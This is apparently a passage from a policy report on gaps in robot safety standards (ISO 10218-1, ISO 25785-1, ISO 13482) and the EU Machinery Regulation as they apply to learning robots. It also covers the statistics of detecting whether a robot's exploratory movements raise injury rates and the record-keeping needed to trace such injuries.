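The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, has no section on learning or AI. Its sections on safety functions cover stopping, speed limits, limits on the robot's range of motion, separation monitoring and force limiting. If a neural network controls the robot's movements, an engineer can apply these functions as a fixed filter on the network's commands. The standard gives no guidance on how to evaluate the network or how often to repeat the tests as the network changes.

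It applies only where the public is excluded and the people present are working adults. It does not cover consumer products, healthcare robots, robots that lift people, or the mobility hazards of an arm mounted on a moving platform.

#### Humanoids and other balancing robots

The international engineering association IEEE (2025) reports that most robot standards assume machines that are fixed in place or stable when they stand still, but a humanoid falls over without power. BSI, the British standards body, describes gaps in the existing standards for such robots: the standard for driverless trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites.

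A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill this gap for workplaces. It had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026, so national experts were still reviewing the text. Novanta, a company that takes part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that the project started in July 2025 with a three-year timeline, which would put publication around the middle of 2028. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the standard covers only industrial sites that exclude or restrict the public, and it leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. A second part will cover how companies install and use these robots.

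European standards bodies plan to adopt the text unchanged. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* lists the Machinery Regulation as the related law. But the regulation will apply more than a year before the standard is due, and some of its requirements are hard for a humanoid to meet. The machine must be stable enough not to fall, a power cut must not create a hazard, and an emergency stop must not add new risks. Where the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. Until the standard appears, each humanoid maker has to justify for itself how close it can come.

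#### Robots in homes and public places

ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014, covers robots outside industry and medicine. By June 2026, its replacement was a final draft awaiting approval. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes a wider scope that includes personal and commercial use. The new text also addresses the conditions under which robots and people touch. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* already calls it the 2026 edition, in an advertisement for a webinar whose topics include AI's influence on safety.

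IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports criticism of the proposed update to the standard from Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea. Lee says the update covers hazards, risk assessment and different situations of use, but sets no limits and offers no test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. If Lee is right, a company could follow the standard and still have to invent its own test of whether a robot predicts residents' behavior well enough. Sárosi likewise found that safety standards for humanoids lag behind the technology.

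### Could anyone tell that exploration caused an injury?

Once learning robots are in use, injury records could show whether probing makes them more dangerous, but serious injuries are probably too rare to show this quickly. Suppose robots that never probe injure one person per million hours and robots that do probe injure two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a company would need about 24 million hours from each group. With a thousand robots in each group working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, this would take 12 years.

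Near misses would give an earlier warning. If they were a thousand times as common as injuries and doubled in the same way, 24,000 hours per group would be enough, and the same fleet would collect those hours in three days. The company would have to check that its near misses predict injuries, because otherwise a robot that often passes close to people at a harmless speed would look worse than one that rarely comes close but moves fast when it does.

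Small pilots can rule out only very high risks. Even if none of the couple of hundred cleanings that Tau had completed by early November led to an injury, the injury rate could still be as high as 1.5% per visit. The record would also cover only a robot with a person at the controls.

The cause of a single injury is also hard to trace. The Machinery Regulation requires records of the safety system's decisions. These may show that the safety filter allowed the arm's movement, but not whether the arm was fetching a part or testing how the worker would react, since the movement can be the same. If the planner uses a bonus for information, the company can record what the robot would have done without it. Implicit dual control has no separate bonus, so an investigator would have to rerun the planner with its predictions of future learning switched off and check whether it still selects the reach.

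The regulation requires a company to keep safety records for only one year, and to produce them only to prove to national authorities that the machine complies. An arm that learned nothing about a worker's reactions in its first month may hurt that worker 14 months later, when a manager lets it come closer, and by then the company may have deleted the first month's records. The requirements due by August 2028 should add the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Companies that test robots on people before then could voluntarily keep older records and note which movements the robot made in order to learn.
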